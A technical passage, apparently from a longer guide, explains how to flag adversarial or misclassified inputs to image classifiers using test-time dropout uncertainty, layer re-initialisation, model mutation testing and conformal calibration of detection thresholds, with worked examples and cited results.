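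Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network, so Gal and Ghahramani replace the posterior with a simpler distribution. It consists of a fixed weight matrix M for each layer, with randomly chosen columns set to zero:

W = M · diag(z)

Each entry of the dropout mask z is 1 with probability 1 − r and 0 otherwise, where r is the dropout rate. Setting a column of a weight matrix to zero has the same effect as switching off the unit that feeds it, so each mask draws one network from a distribution over networks. "Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" shows that dropout training brings this distribution as close as it can, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. Averaging the outputs of T passes, each with a new mask, approximates the average over all networks in the distribution, and the spread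 of those outputs measures the model's uncertainty.

This interpretation assumes that the network was trained with dropout before every weight layer and with a penalty on large weights. The penalty represents the prior, the beliefs about the weights before any data. In their MNIST experiment, however, the authors applied dropout only before the last fully connected layer, which they describe as the usual practice.

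In that experiment, Gal and Ghahramani ran 100 passes on each of 12 rotations of an image of the digit 1. The predicted digit changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7. For the images in the middle, the logits of the competing digits varied so much that their ranges overlapped, even though a single pass could give the winning digit a high probability. They suggest asking a person to label such images.

The spread also depends on the network's design. When they trained networks on atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements and made predictions far beyond the data, the spread kept growing with ReLU activations but levelled off with tanh, an S-shaped activation function. Two networks trained on the same data can therefore give very different uncertainty estimates for the same unfamiliar input.

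### The variance score

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, turned this spread into a detector for adversarial examples. If F_t is the list of class probabilities from pass t, and F̄ is the average list over T passes, the score is

U = (1/T) Σ F_tᵀF_t − F̄ᵀF̄

The first term is the average squared length of the outputs, and the second is the squared length of the average output. Their difference is the variance of each class's probability, summed over the classes.

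Suppose 30 passes all give "cat" a probability of 1. Both terms are then 1, and the score is 0. If one pass gives "dog" a probability of 1 instead, the average output is 29/30 for cat and 1/30 for dog. Its squared length is 0.936, so the score is 0.064. With three such passes, the score is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. In general, if a share q of the passes switches completely from one class to another, the score is 2q(1 − q).

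The score can also rise without any flips. If the probability of "cat" alternates between 0.96 and 0.74 and the rest goes to "dog", every pass predicts "cat" but the score is 0.024. This score and the score for a single complete change of class in 30 passes are both above the threshold of 0.02 that Carlini and Wagner used when they re-tested the detector.

With that threshold, the detector caught 96% of the MNIST images altered by two early attacks, the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel in a single step, and JSMA, which changes a few pixels at a time. Its false-positive rate was below 1%. Carlini and Wagner regard both attacks as weaker than their own, so the test conditions favoured the detector. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, mistakenly report the 96% as a result for CIFAR-10.

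Before reusing the threshold, it helps to check how the software computes the score, because Carlini and Wagner sum the variances over the classes, while Feinman and colleagues describe taking the mean. With ten classes, a threshold of 0.02 on the sum is equivalent to 0.002 on the mean.

### What Feinman and colleagues found

Feinman and colleagues ran 50 passes per image with a dropout rate of 0.5, applied after the last pooling layer and the fully connected layers that follow it. On CIFAR-10, the variance across passes was higher for the attacked image than for its original in 75% of pairs for the fast gradient sign method and in about 93% for both JSMA and Carlini and Wagner's attack. The attacked images also usually had a higher variance than copies with a similar amount of random noise, so the increase wasn't just the result of changing the image.

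They also tested two versions of the basic iterative method, an attack that takes many small gradient steps. One version stopped as soon as the label changed, and raised the variance in 83% of the CIFAR-10 pairs. The other continued for a fixed number of steps, well past the boundary, and raised it in only 4%. This difference fits the expression 2q(1 − q), which is highest when the passes split evenly and falls to zero when they all agree on the wrong class. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, similarly found that dropout uncertainty tracked the strength of an attack only around the point where the prediction began to change.

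Feinman and colleagues therefore added a second measure, kernel density. It compares the image's activations in the last hidden layer with those of training images from the predicted class, and a low density means few of those images have similar activations. For the attack that went well past the boundary, the density fell in 99% of the CIFAR-10 pairs. A logistic regression that combined the two measures, trained on examples of attacks, reached an overall AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST and 0.86 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 at least, much of this performance came from density, although people sometimes quote both figures as evidence for dropout.

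### Entropy, mutual information and variance

The variance score is only one way to summarise the passes. Another is predictive entropy, which measures how evenly the average output F̄ is spread over the classes:

H(F̄) = −Σ F̄_c log F̄_c

Entropy is high if the passes disagree, but it's also high if every pass gives the same uncertain answer. Mutual information separates these cases by subtracting the average entropy of the individual passes:

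I = H(F̄) − (1/T) Σ H(F_t)

In the Bayesian interpretation, I is how much we would learn about the weights from the input's true label. If every probable network gives the same 50–50 answer, the label gives us no information about which network is right.

The table works through four cases with two classes, using natural logarithms.

| Outputs over the passes | Entropy | Mutual information | Variance score |
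|---|---|---|---|
| Every pass: cat 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every pass: cat 50%, dog 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the passes: cat 100%; half: dog 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 29 passes: cat 100%; 1 pass: dog 100% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.064 |

The second row could represent a handwritten digit that might be a 1 or a 7. The network may have seen many digits like it, and more data wouldn't make it clearer. An entropy detector would flag the digit, but mutual information and variance would not.

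*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) shows that the variance score is the first term in a series expansion of mutual information, which may explain why the score works fairly well in practice. The two measures can still rank decisions differently, because mutual information gives more weight to changes in the probability of an unlikely class. If the probability of "cat" alternates between 0.51 and 0.49, both measures are about 0.0002. If it alternates between 0.99 and 0.97, the variance score is the same but mutual information is about 13 times larger.

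Smith and Gal's case for mutual information depends on the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie away from natural images, where the training data does little to constrain the network, so networks drawn from the posterior should give different predictions. To test part of this hypothesis, they blended pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels produced two overlaid digits, unlike anything in the training data. Averaging in the compressed representation of an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images) produced plausible but ambiguous digits. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend wherever the class was unclear, but mutual information had a clear peak only for the overlaid digits.

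They then attacked a network that distinguishes cat photographs from dog photographs, running 20 passes per image. The ordinary images used for comparison included noisy copies. For the basic iterative method at the smaller of two attack sizes, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.73 and entropy had 0.07. An AUROC of 0.07 means that the attacked images nearly always had lower entropy than the ordinary ones. The attack made the average prediction more one-sided, while many ordinary photographs were ambiguous to the network. Flagging low entropy instead would have given an AUROC of 0.93 on this test, but it would miss an attack that stops at the decision boundary, where the classes are almost equally likely.

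An AUROC of 0.73 is useful but modest, and mutual information did worse against a one-step gradient attack of the same size. It scored 0.56 on the attacked images and 0.50, no better than guessing, on those whose label had changed. Mutual information is also limited as a detector because it can never exceed the entropy of the average output, so an attack that makes this average one-sided enough also forces mutual information down.

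### Regions of false confidence

Smith and Gal also looked for inputs where dropout fails to show uncertainty. They trained an autoencoder that represented each MNIST digit with only two numbers, so they could lay out all its possible images on a flat map. For each point on the map, they generated the image, ran the dropout network on it and recorded the uncertainty. Near the training data, the results were reasonable. Further away, they found "holes" where the images were meaningless but the dropout passes agreed confidently on a digit, such as a 2 in one example.

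One proposed explanation for why dropout misses some mistakes is that it samples from too narrow a range of networks. Many different sets of weights can fit the same training data, but every dropout mask switches off parts of the same trained network. The sampled networks may therefore share mistakes that an independently trained network would not make. Running 1,000 passes instead of 30 won't reveal a mistake that they all share.

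Training even a few dropout networks from different random starting weights and pooling their passes removed some of the holes. The pooled passes may still not cover the full posterior, and each extra network requires another training run. The holes may also help explain why dropout networks remain open to attack, since an optimiser can search for these regions.

### Choosing which units to switch off

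Ordinary dropout gives every unit in a layer the same chance of being switched off. Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019), in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, instead choose these chances separately for each image to make its uncertainty as low as possible. They do this to reduce false positives. They expect the optimisation to lower the uncertainty of an ordinary image more than that of an attacked one, because the network is less stable on the attacked image.

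The method first runs the full network on the image and records the activations. It then makes C random draws from the units in each layer, with replacement, and keeps every unit that it draws at least once. If unit i has probability p_i in each draw, the chance of keeping it is

π_i = 1 − (1 − p_i)^C

The method divides each surviving activation by π_i to preserve its average. The total variance of the layer's activations is then Σ a_i²(1/π_i − 1), and the method chooses the probabilities p_i to minimise it. Sheikholeslami and colleagues reduce a close approximation of this problem to solving for one unknown in each layer, which avoids what could be a search over thousands of numbers.

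When C is small, the best p_i is roughly proportional to the size of the activation. With activations (2, 1) and a single draw, equal probabilities give a total variance of 5. Probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 reduce it to 4. A larger C keeps more units. With equal probabilities, a large layer keeps about 63% of its units when there are as many draws as units, and about 98% when there are four times as many draws.

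The tests used 20 passes, with mutual information as the score. Against a mixture of attacks, the optimised probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.76 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.72 for ordinary dropout, and 0.70 compared with 0.66 on cat and dog photographs. But ordinary dropout did slightly better against the basic iterative method on CIFAR-10, with 0.70 compared with 0.67 at the smaller attack size. The mixture is the more realistic comparison because it used one group of settings for every attack, while the tests on individual attacks used settings tuned to each one.

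### Rate, layers and number of passes

For a network trained with dropout, the natural dropout rate at test time is the one used in training. Gal and Ghahramani used 0.5 for their MNIST network, 0.1 or 0.2 for the carbon dioxide data, and 0.05 or less for small networks with 50 hidden units. Whether the tanh networks started with a rate of 0.1 or 0.2 made almost no difference to their uncertainty by the end of training, because the weights had adapted to the rate. The weights can't adapt if the rate is changed only at test time. Sheikholeslami and colleagues point out that keeping too few units destroys the information that identifies even an ordinary image, and keeping too many makes the passes nearly identical.

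As with noise, perturbing only the last few layers saves computation, but it can't reveal instability in the earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, Sheikholeslami and colleagues got their best result against the mixture of attacks by sampling units in the fourth of five blocks. With ordinary dropout, the fifth block was best against the mixture but the second was best against the basic iterative method, so an engineer who doesn't know which attack to expect has no obvious choice of block.

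Carlini and Wagner found that the number of passes made little difference above 20. That may hold for average performance, but a decision whose score is near the threshold can still get a different result each time. Suppose that a decision flips completely in 1% of passes. Its score over a large number of passes would be 0.0198, just below the threshold of 0.02. With 30 passes, there's a 26% chance of at least one flip, which is enough to flag the input. Reusing the same 30 masks for every input makes the result repeatable, but an attacker who learned the masks could optimise against those 30 networks alone.

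### Networks trained without dropout

The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the need for dropout as a severe limitation of Feinman and colleagues' detector. It notes that batch normalisation, which standardises the scale of activations during training, had prevented overfitting better than dropout. Many networks therefore have no dropout layers to leave on, and the same problem arises with language models trained without dropout.

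One option is to switch off units even if the network was trained without dropout, which Ledda and colleagues call "dropout injection". The method of Sheikholeslami and colleagues also works on networks that are already trained. Because the weights never adapted to missing units, Gal and Ghahramani's derivation no longer applies, and the passes are better understood as an ordinary perturbation test. A dropout rate of 0.5 also doubles the average squared activation, which can disrupt later layers that use a scale fixed during training. It makes sense to start with a low rate and raise it only while the network stays accurate on the calibration set.

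Retraining part of the network is a compromise. For their cats-and-dogs test, Smith and Gal took a network trained on ImageNet, replaced its final layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer, and trained only the new layers. Averaging the dropout passes gave lower accuracy than a single run without dropout. They suspect the dropout rate was too high, since only some of the network's features help to tell cats from dogs.

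Dropout's main advantage over other uncertainty methods is that it needs only one trained network, whereas deep ensembles train several from different random starting weights and compare their outputs. Ledda and colleagues (2023) note that ensembles can outperform test-time dropout. They also describe methods that need only a single pass, such as one that learns a central point for each class and measures uncertainty as the distance to the nearest one. Tuna and colleagues found that no single measure worked best in every condition on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They got their best results by combining dropout uncertainty with a measure of how close an image's last-layer activations were to those of its predicted class.

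## Resampling or altering a layer's weights

Test-time dropout changes a network's weights in a limited way, because each mask sets some columns of a weight matrix to zero. Other tests replace all the weights in a layer or alter a small share of the weights throughout the network. Replacing a layer's weights shows how much the model depends on that layer, and altering a small share of the weights can give a flip rate for a single input.

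### Restoring a layer or drawing it afresh

Before training, the software gives every weight a random value from a chosen distribution. Training then adjusts these values. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, saved the weights before training and after every epoch, which is one pass through the training data. They then took the finished network and replaced the weights of one layer at a time, in two ways:

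- Re-initialisation restores the weights that the layer had before training, or after some earlier epoch.
- Re-randomisation draws new weights from the distribution that supplied the initial ones.

They left the other layers unchanged and measured the accuracy of the mixed network without retraining it. They call the layer ambient if accuracy hardly falls and critical otherwise. They set no numerical cut-off between the two because the contrast in their results was sharp. The journal version, *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2022), calls ambient layers "robust", and other papers call them "auxiliary".

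The same layer can be ambient under one test and critical under the other. In a network with three fully connected hidden layers, trained on MNIST, re-randomising any layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, but after re-initialisation only the first layer was critical. This is probably because the later layers developed around a particular set of random weights during training. Restoring those weights lets the first layer's output reach the end of the network in a form that the other layers can use, while a new random set scrambles it.

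*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) repeated both tests on 100 MNIST networks, each with five hidden layers of 512 units. The networks had an average accuracy of 96.8%. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Replaced layer | Re-initialised | Re-randomised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 86.7 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 86.6 |
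| 4 | 1.4 | 87.4 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 87.0 |
| 6 (output) | 7.0 | 86.8 |

An ambient layer can still affect the outputs. Re-initialising layer 4 lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, but it changed about 3% of the predictions and raised the average loss, which also penalises low confidence in the right answer, by 0.32.

### Where the critical layers are

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 in VGG networks, an older design that passes image data through a long chain of layers. The early layers were critical and the late ones could be reset to their initial weights, but more layers were critical than in the MNIST networks. Fully connected networks with wider layers had more robust later layers, although this effect was weaker on CIFAR-10, the harder task, than on MNIST.

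ResNets are different because their layers come in residual blocks. Each block adds its result to its own input:

output = a + g(a)

If the block's weights are random, g(a) is noise, but the skip connection still passes a through. Many residual blocks were therefore ambient under both tests. The critical blocks were spread through the network, typically at the start of each stage, where the image representation changes size and the skip connection can't just copy its input.

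Re-initialising one block other than those first blocks reduced a 50-layer ResNet's average accuracy from 91.6% to 90.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 65.3% to 61.5% on ImageNet. With 152 layers, accuracy fell less, from 91.5% to 91.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.3% to 67.6% on ImageNet. These networks had no batch normalisation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights), which explains some of the low ImageNet accuracy. The general pattern remained when Zhang and colleagues added both.

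Resetting several ambient layers together can hurt a network's performance even when resetting any one of them does little harm. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the ambient layers at once, the deeper ResNets performed badly. Resetting every other block worked much better, and by choosing carefully, they could reset about half the layers.

Mason-Williams and colleagues tested whether a statistic computed from the weights alone, without running any data, could identify critical layers. The statistic, α, describes the spread of a weight matrix's eigenvalues, and earlier work had proposed it as a sign of good training. It didn't separate critical layers from ambient ones. It also didn't separate re-initialised layers from re-randomised ones, even though the difference in accuracy was often more than 80 points. They also found no connection between α and performance when they re-randomised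 layers in larger models. In GPT-2, a language model from 2019, randomising one layer often made little difference to performance, whatever the value of α.

### Training methods and output probabilities

Accuracy misses some changes, for instance if a network goes from one wrong answer to another. Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, therefore compared the output probabilities directly. If p is the list of class probabilities before re-randomisation and q is the list afterwards, the change for one image is the cosine distance

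1 − (p · q) / (|p| |q|)

The distance is 0 if the two lists are the same and 1 if they have no class in common. A layer's criticality is the average distance over 10,000 ImageNet images and three random draws. Computing it doesn't require correct labels, but it doesn't measure how often the predicted label flips. If the probabilities of cat and dog go from 0.70 and 0.30 to 0.55 and 0.45, the distance is 0.04 and the label stays the same. If they go from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.45 and 0.55, the label flips but the distance is only 0.02.

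Gavrikov and colleagues applied the measure to 50 ResNet-50 models that had the same architecture and training images but different training methods. The first convolution and the output layer were critical in every model, but no layer was ambient in every model. One convolution in the third stage had an average criticality of 36%, but 95% in a model trained with PixMix, which mixes training photographs with complex patterns. So a list of critical layers from one model may not hold for another, even if the architecture is identical.

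Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered by an attack, raised average criticality, and stronger attacks during training raised it more. The abstract contrasts adversarial training with methods that make early layers more important, but in the detailed results, most of the increase was in the first two of the four stages. Criticality in the last stage barely changed or fell slightly. Newer training recipes and several self-supervised methods, which learn mostly from unlabelled images, also made early layers more critical but left many later layers ambient.

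The adversarially trained networks depended on more of their layers, although their training was meant to make them resistant to attack, so high criticality doesn't imply that a model is fragile. It doesn't indicate accuracy either. Across all 50 models, the rank correlation between average criticality and accuracy was −0.46, and it weakened to −0.17 without the adversarially trained models. Individual criticality values can also be unreliable, since the standard error over the three draws was as high as 45% for a few layers in some models.

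### Why a layer test doesn't flag a decision

Both whole-layer tests measure how a model depends on a layer, averaged over many inputs. Results for a single photograph are hard to use, because altering a critical layer changes the label of nearly every photograph, including the easy ones. Re-initialisation also provides only one altered network for each layer and saved epoch, which is too few to estimate a flip rate well.

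Ambient blocks are more promising because most decisions stay the same after the change. Zhang and colleagues tried a related idea as a defence rather than a detector. They prepared four sets of random weights for each residual block and, on every run, swapped one of them into a randomly chosen block. For a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 91.1% to 89.5%, while accuracy under the one-step fast gradient sign attack rose from 12.8% to 69.9%. Under a stronger attack with many steps, accuracy was only 6.7%. They warn that an attack designed for randomised networks might defeat the defence completely.

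A test for single decisions needs many altered networks that still work. Model mutation testing generates them with much smaller changes.

### Model mutation testing

Software engineers use mutation testing to check whether a set of tests is thorough, by putting small artificial faults into a program and counting how many the tests catch. *TensorMutation* (2026) traces the first versions for neural networks to two tools from 2018, MuNN and DeepMutation. Some mutations change the training data or the training program, so each altered network needs its own training run, while others change the trained network directly.

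Wang and colleagues turned the idea around and used altered networks to test the input. They took four operators from DeepMutation that work on a finished network:

- Gaussian fuzzing replaces selected weights with random draws that have the same mean and standard deviation as the layer's weights.
- Weight shuffling rearranges the incoming weights of selected units.
- Neuron switch exchanges the weights of units within a layer.
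- Neuron activation inverse multiplies a unit's incoming weights by −1.

The neuron switch changes the toy network's activations from (2, 1) to (1, 2). The logits become 2 for cat, 3 for dog and 2 for horse, so the label flips to "dog". Inverting the first unit instead changes its sum from 2 to −2, which ReLU sets to zero. The logits are then 0, 1 and 1, a tie between dog and horse.

A real network has many more neurons, and Wang and colleagues altered only a few of them. Their MNIST network had 236 neurons, of which they changed 1%, 3% or 5%. Their CIFAR-10 network had 7,914, of which they changed between 0.3% and 0.7%. For each setting, they used 500 altered networks that kept at least 90% of the original accuracy. The original CIFAR-10 network classified 90.5% of test images correctly, so an altered copy had to reach about 81.5%.

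The label change rate is then a flip rate in which each run uses a different one of these networks. The 90% rule partly determines the result, because a network that keeps most of its accuracy can't change the labels of many images that the original network classified correctly. The rule doesn't limit label changes in this way for images that the original network got wrong. Wang and colleagues also checked the rule on the test set that supplied their ordinary images, so a stricter evaluation would use separate images for each.

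### Results for ordinary, misclassified and attacked images

The table gives average label change rates for neuron activation inverse, at the settings Wang and colleagues chose for their detection tests (5% of neurons for MNIST and 0.5% for CIFAR-10). The AUROC compares each group with correctly classified images. The DeepFool attack looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the decision boundary, and the black-box attack trains a substitute network and attacks that instead.

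| Images | MNIST rate | MNIST AUROC | CIFAR-10 rate | CIFAR-10 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 3.9% | – | 5.1% | – |
| Misclassified, not attacked | 32.5% | 0.97 | 32.2% | 0.92 |
| Fast gradient sign | 54.5% | 0.97 | 27.9% | 0.90 |
| JSMA | 59.1% | 1.00 | 47.8% | 0.97 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 27.7% | 0.96 | 34.0% | 0.93 |
| DeepFool | 50.3% | 0.99 | 47.7% | 0.97 |
| Black-box | 54.0% | 0.98 | 21.7% | 0.87 |

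Wang and colleagues' explanation, that attacked images lie just across the decision boundary, fits DeepFool well but is incomplete. Carlini and Wagner's attack also minimizes the change to the image, yet on MNIST it had the lowest rate of the five attacks. The fast gradient sign method, which doesn't minimize the change, had one of the highest. Its changes to the MNIST digits were large, and the altered networks may have disagreed because the images no longer looked much like digits from the training set.

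The detector uses a sequential test to decide after each run whether to stop or try another altered network. The detection rates below are averages over the attacks and the misclassified images together.

| Operator | MNIST detection | MNIST false positives | CIFAR-10 detection | CIFAR-10 false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron activation inverse | 96.4% | 10.3% | 90.6% | 26.0% |
| Gaussian fuzzing | 94.9% | 9.2% | 85.5% | 20.7% |
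| Weight shuffling | 91.4% | 7.1% | 74.8% | 18.4% |
| Neuron switch | 83.9% | 5.3% | 56.6% | 15.4% |

Neuron activation inverse needed the fewest altered networks, averaging 74 for MNIST and 86 for CIFAR-10, while neuron switch averaged 145 and 303. Wang and colleagues recommend neuron activation inverse or fuzzing. But a false-positive rate of 20% or more on CIFAR-10 would be too high for most uses and is far above Carlini and Wagner's 1% standard.

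Neuron activation inverse had mixed results compared with other detectors. On CIFAR-10, it beat Feinman and colleagues' combination of dropout and density on all three attacks for which both had results, though only barely on Carlini and Wagner's. Randomly changing the image instead of the network worked better against the fast gradient sign and black-box attacks, but worse against JSMA and Carlini and Wagner's attack.

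### What the misclassified images show

On CIFAR-10, images that the network misclassifies without an attack overlap so much with attacked images that the method is best understood as detecting likely errors, only some of which come from attacks.

This affects how many flags to expect when nobody is attacking. Out of 1,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the network classifies about 905 correctly and 95 incorrectly. Neuron activation inverse would flag about 235 of the correct ones and, if it detects mistakes at its average rate, about 86 of the incorrect ones. Roughly a quarter of these 320 or so flags would be on misclassified images.

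The method's AUROC for detecting misclassified CIFAR-10 images was 0.92 after running hundreds of altered networks, which is no better than the 0.93 Hendrycks and Gimpel got from a single normal run. The networks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they give no reason to think that the extra runs help detect ordinary mistakes.

Perturbing the input may separate attacks from mistakes more clearly. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*, made 1,000 slightly altered copies of each image without changing the network. With the smallest alterations, the label changed in an average of 42% of copies for misclassified CIFAR-10 images, compared with 54% for Carlini and Wagner's attack, 62% for the fast gradient sign method and 69% for JSMA. The rates for individual images could still overlap a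 lot between these groups.

More recent work uses mutated networks mainly to decide what to test. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) trains a second model to imitate the one under test, then mutates the imitation. It ranks adversarial inputs by how much the mutated copies disagree, so that testers can start with those most likely to expose a mistake. Because a ranking needs no threshold, the score can be useful here even if it is poor at flagging individual inputs. *MuFF* (2025) uses mutation for its original purpose, checking test sets. Its operators weaken weights or neurons in finer steps, and it generates mutated networks 61 times faster than DeepCrime, an earlier tool.

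### Stored networks or noisy activations

Most of the time in model mutation testing is spent finding altered networks that pass the accuracy rule. Using neuron activation inverse on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues needed about 16 seconds to produce each network but only 0.3 milliseconds to run an image through it. With about 70 networks per image, the test would take nearly 19 minutes if it created them on demand and about 20 milliseconds if they were ready. Preparing 500 networks takes a little over two hours and only has to be done once.

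Storage becomes a problem with large models. For a network with 10 million weights at four bytes each, 500 full copies take 20 gigabytes. For a language model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, they take 7 terabytes. Storing only the changes, or the random seed that produced them, takes less space, but the software still has to apply a different set of changes before each run.

Adding noise to activations doesn't require storing copies of the network or checking the accuracy of every draw, although the engineer must still choose a noise level that leaves the network reasonably accurate. Many noisy runs of one input can also share the same weights and be processed in one batch. Stored networks, like reused dropout masks, give repeatable scores, but they also give an attacker who knows about them a fixed target.

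In some cases the two methods are identical. A layer with input a computes φ(Wa + b), where b is the list of offsets, also called biases. Adding δ to the offsets gives

φ(Wa + b + δ)

Adding δ to a layer's offsets has the same effect as adding δ to its weighted sums before the activation function. Adding δ after the activation function usually gives a different result. With ReLU, the two agree only for units that are active both before and after the change. A unit with a weighted sum of −1 stays at zero if its offset rises by 0.5, but goes to 0.5 if we add the same amount to its output.

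A change to the weights also shifts the sums, by an amount that depends on the input. If E is a matrix of small changes, then

(W + E)a + b = (Wa + b) + Ea

If the entries of E are independent normal draws with standard deviation τ, then for a single input, each sum receives independent normal noise with standard deviation τ|a|. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and a root-mean-square activation of 1, |a| is 64, so a τ of 0.003 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.19 to every sum. An engineer can therefore measure the flip rate for Gaussian weight noise in such a layer by adding the equivalent noise to the sums instead of altering the weights.

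The shortcut needs more care in convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. Changing one offset shifts a whole map of activations by the same amount, while independent noise differs from position to position and partly cancels out when a later layer averages over positions. If that layer averages 64 positions, changing the offset by 0.2 can shift the average by 0.2, but independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 would typically shift it by only 0.025. To imitate a changed offset, the engineer has to draw one random number for each map and add it at every position.

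## Setting the threshold for a flag

An engineer usually sets the threshold by looking at how ordinary inputs score.

### From a percentile to a guarantee

Suppose the engineer wants to flag 1% of ordinary inputs. They run the test on a calibration set of 1,000 ordinary inputs, sort the scores and set the threshold at the 99th percentile, which is the 990th smallest score, so that ten scores lie above it. This threshold is slightly too low because it was fitted to the calibration scores, and a new ordinary input has a little more than a 1% chance of scoring above it.

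Conformal prediction, a family of methods for deriving error guarantees from a calibration set, corrects for this. With n calibration scores and a target false-positive rate of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,000 inputs and a 1% target, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 990.99, so the threshold is the 991st smallest score. The detector flags any later input that scores strictly higher. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Large Shifts*, use this rule for a detector of adversarial examples that looks for inconsistencies between layers.

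If a new input is ordinary in the same way as the 1,000 calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 1,001 ranks in the combined set. The detector flags it only if its score is in the top ten, so the probability of a false positive is 10/1,001, or just under 1%. With the 990th score as the threshold, the probability would be 11/1,001, or about 1.1%. The correction matters more for small sets. With 100 calibration inputs, the plain percentile gives a false-positive rate of about 2%, twice the target. With fewer than 99, k is larger than n and no threshold can guarantee 1%, so the rule flags nothing.

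The guarantee requires the calibration scores and future ordinary scores to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. In practice, future ordinary inputs have to resemble the calibration set. The guarantee does not depend on the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the network.

The engineer must also decide how to compute the score before looking at the calibration set. Choosing the noise level σ because it gives a convenient threshold on those 1,000 inputs would invalidate the argument, since the score would then depend on the calibration inputs but not on the new input. Yun and colleagues therefore used separate sets of CIFAR-10 images: 40,000 to fit the trainable parts of their detector, 5,000 to put its scores on a common scale, 5,000 to set the threshold and 5,000 to check it.

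The 1% false-positive rate is an average over possible calibration sets, and the rate from an engineer's one set may be higher or lower. For the 1,000-input example, the rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, and 95% of sets give a rate between roughly 0.5% and 1.7%. With 10,000 inputs, the standard deviation falls to 0.1 points. Yun and colleagues measured this variation for a 5% target and found a standard deviation of 2 points with calibration sets of 100 images and 0.6 points with sets of 1,000. When they calibrated on the full 5,000 images, the rate on the final 5,000 was 5.58%.

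A minor problem with flip rates is that 30 runs can produce only 31 different scores, so many inputs tie. If 965 of 1,000 calibration inputs flip at most three times, 28 flip four times and seven flip more often, the 991st smallest score is four flips in 30. The detector then flags only inputs with five or more flips, for a false-positive rate of about 0.7%. The guarantee still holds, but the detector misses some attacks it would have caught at a 1% rate. A finer score, such as the average margin over the runs, can break the ties.

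### Sampling error in the score

A larger calibration set makes the threshold more accurate but does nothing for the score of an individual input. If a decision has a true flip rate of q, the rate measured over T runs has a standard deviation of

√(q(1 − q)/T)

If a decision's true flip rate is 5%, the rate measured over 30 runs has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, nearly as large as the rate itself. Such a decision shows no flips in 21% of 30-run tests and four or more in 6%. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 point takes 475 runs.

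The false-positive guarantee holds even when the scores are very noisy, because the calibration scores contain the same noise and the new score is still equally likely to hold any rank. The guarantee breaks if calibration and deployment use different numbers of runs. Suppose every ordinary input has a true flip rate of 2%, and the threshold is meant to flag 1% of ordinary inputs. With 1,000 runs per calibration input, the measured rates cluster tightly and the threshold comes out at about 3.1%. If the deployed test then uses 30 runs to save time, a single flip gives a rate of 3.3%, which is above the threshold, so the test flags the 45% of ordinary inputs that flip at least once.

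With too few runs, the main problem is that the test misses more attacked inputs. The next table is based on assumed true flip rates of 2% for ordinary inputs and 10% for attacked inputs. The threshold is the lowest flip count that keeps the false-positive rate at or below 1%.

| Runs | Flips needed for a flag | Ordinary inputs flagged | Attacked inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 0.3% | 35% |
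| 100 | 7 | 0.4% | 88% |
| 200 | 10 | 0.7% | over 99% |

The network's decision flips more often on some ordinary inputs than on some attacked ones, and more runs can't remove that overlap. An engineer can check whether the problem is too few runs or real overlap by scoring the calibration set twice with fresh randomness. If the two rankings differ a lot, more runs should help. If they agree but attacked and ordinary inputs still mix, the score can't fully separate them.

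### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Using a fixed number of runs wastes time on easy cases. In mutation testing, Wang and colleagues use the sequential probability ratio test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

The engineer first chooses two flip rates, one that should pass and one that should lead to a flag. With 2% and 10%, the evidence after n runs and z flips is the ratio of the probabilities of that result under the two rates:

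ratio = (0.10/0.02)^z · (0.90/0.98)^(n−z)

Every flip multiplies the ratio by 5, and every run without one multiplies it by about 0.918. For error rates of 5% each way, the test flags the input when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and clears it when the ratio falls to 1/19. (Wang and colleagues write the ratio the other way up, so in their version low values lead to a flag.)

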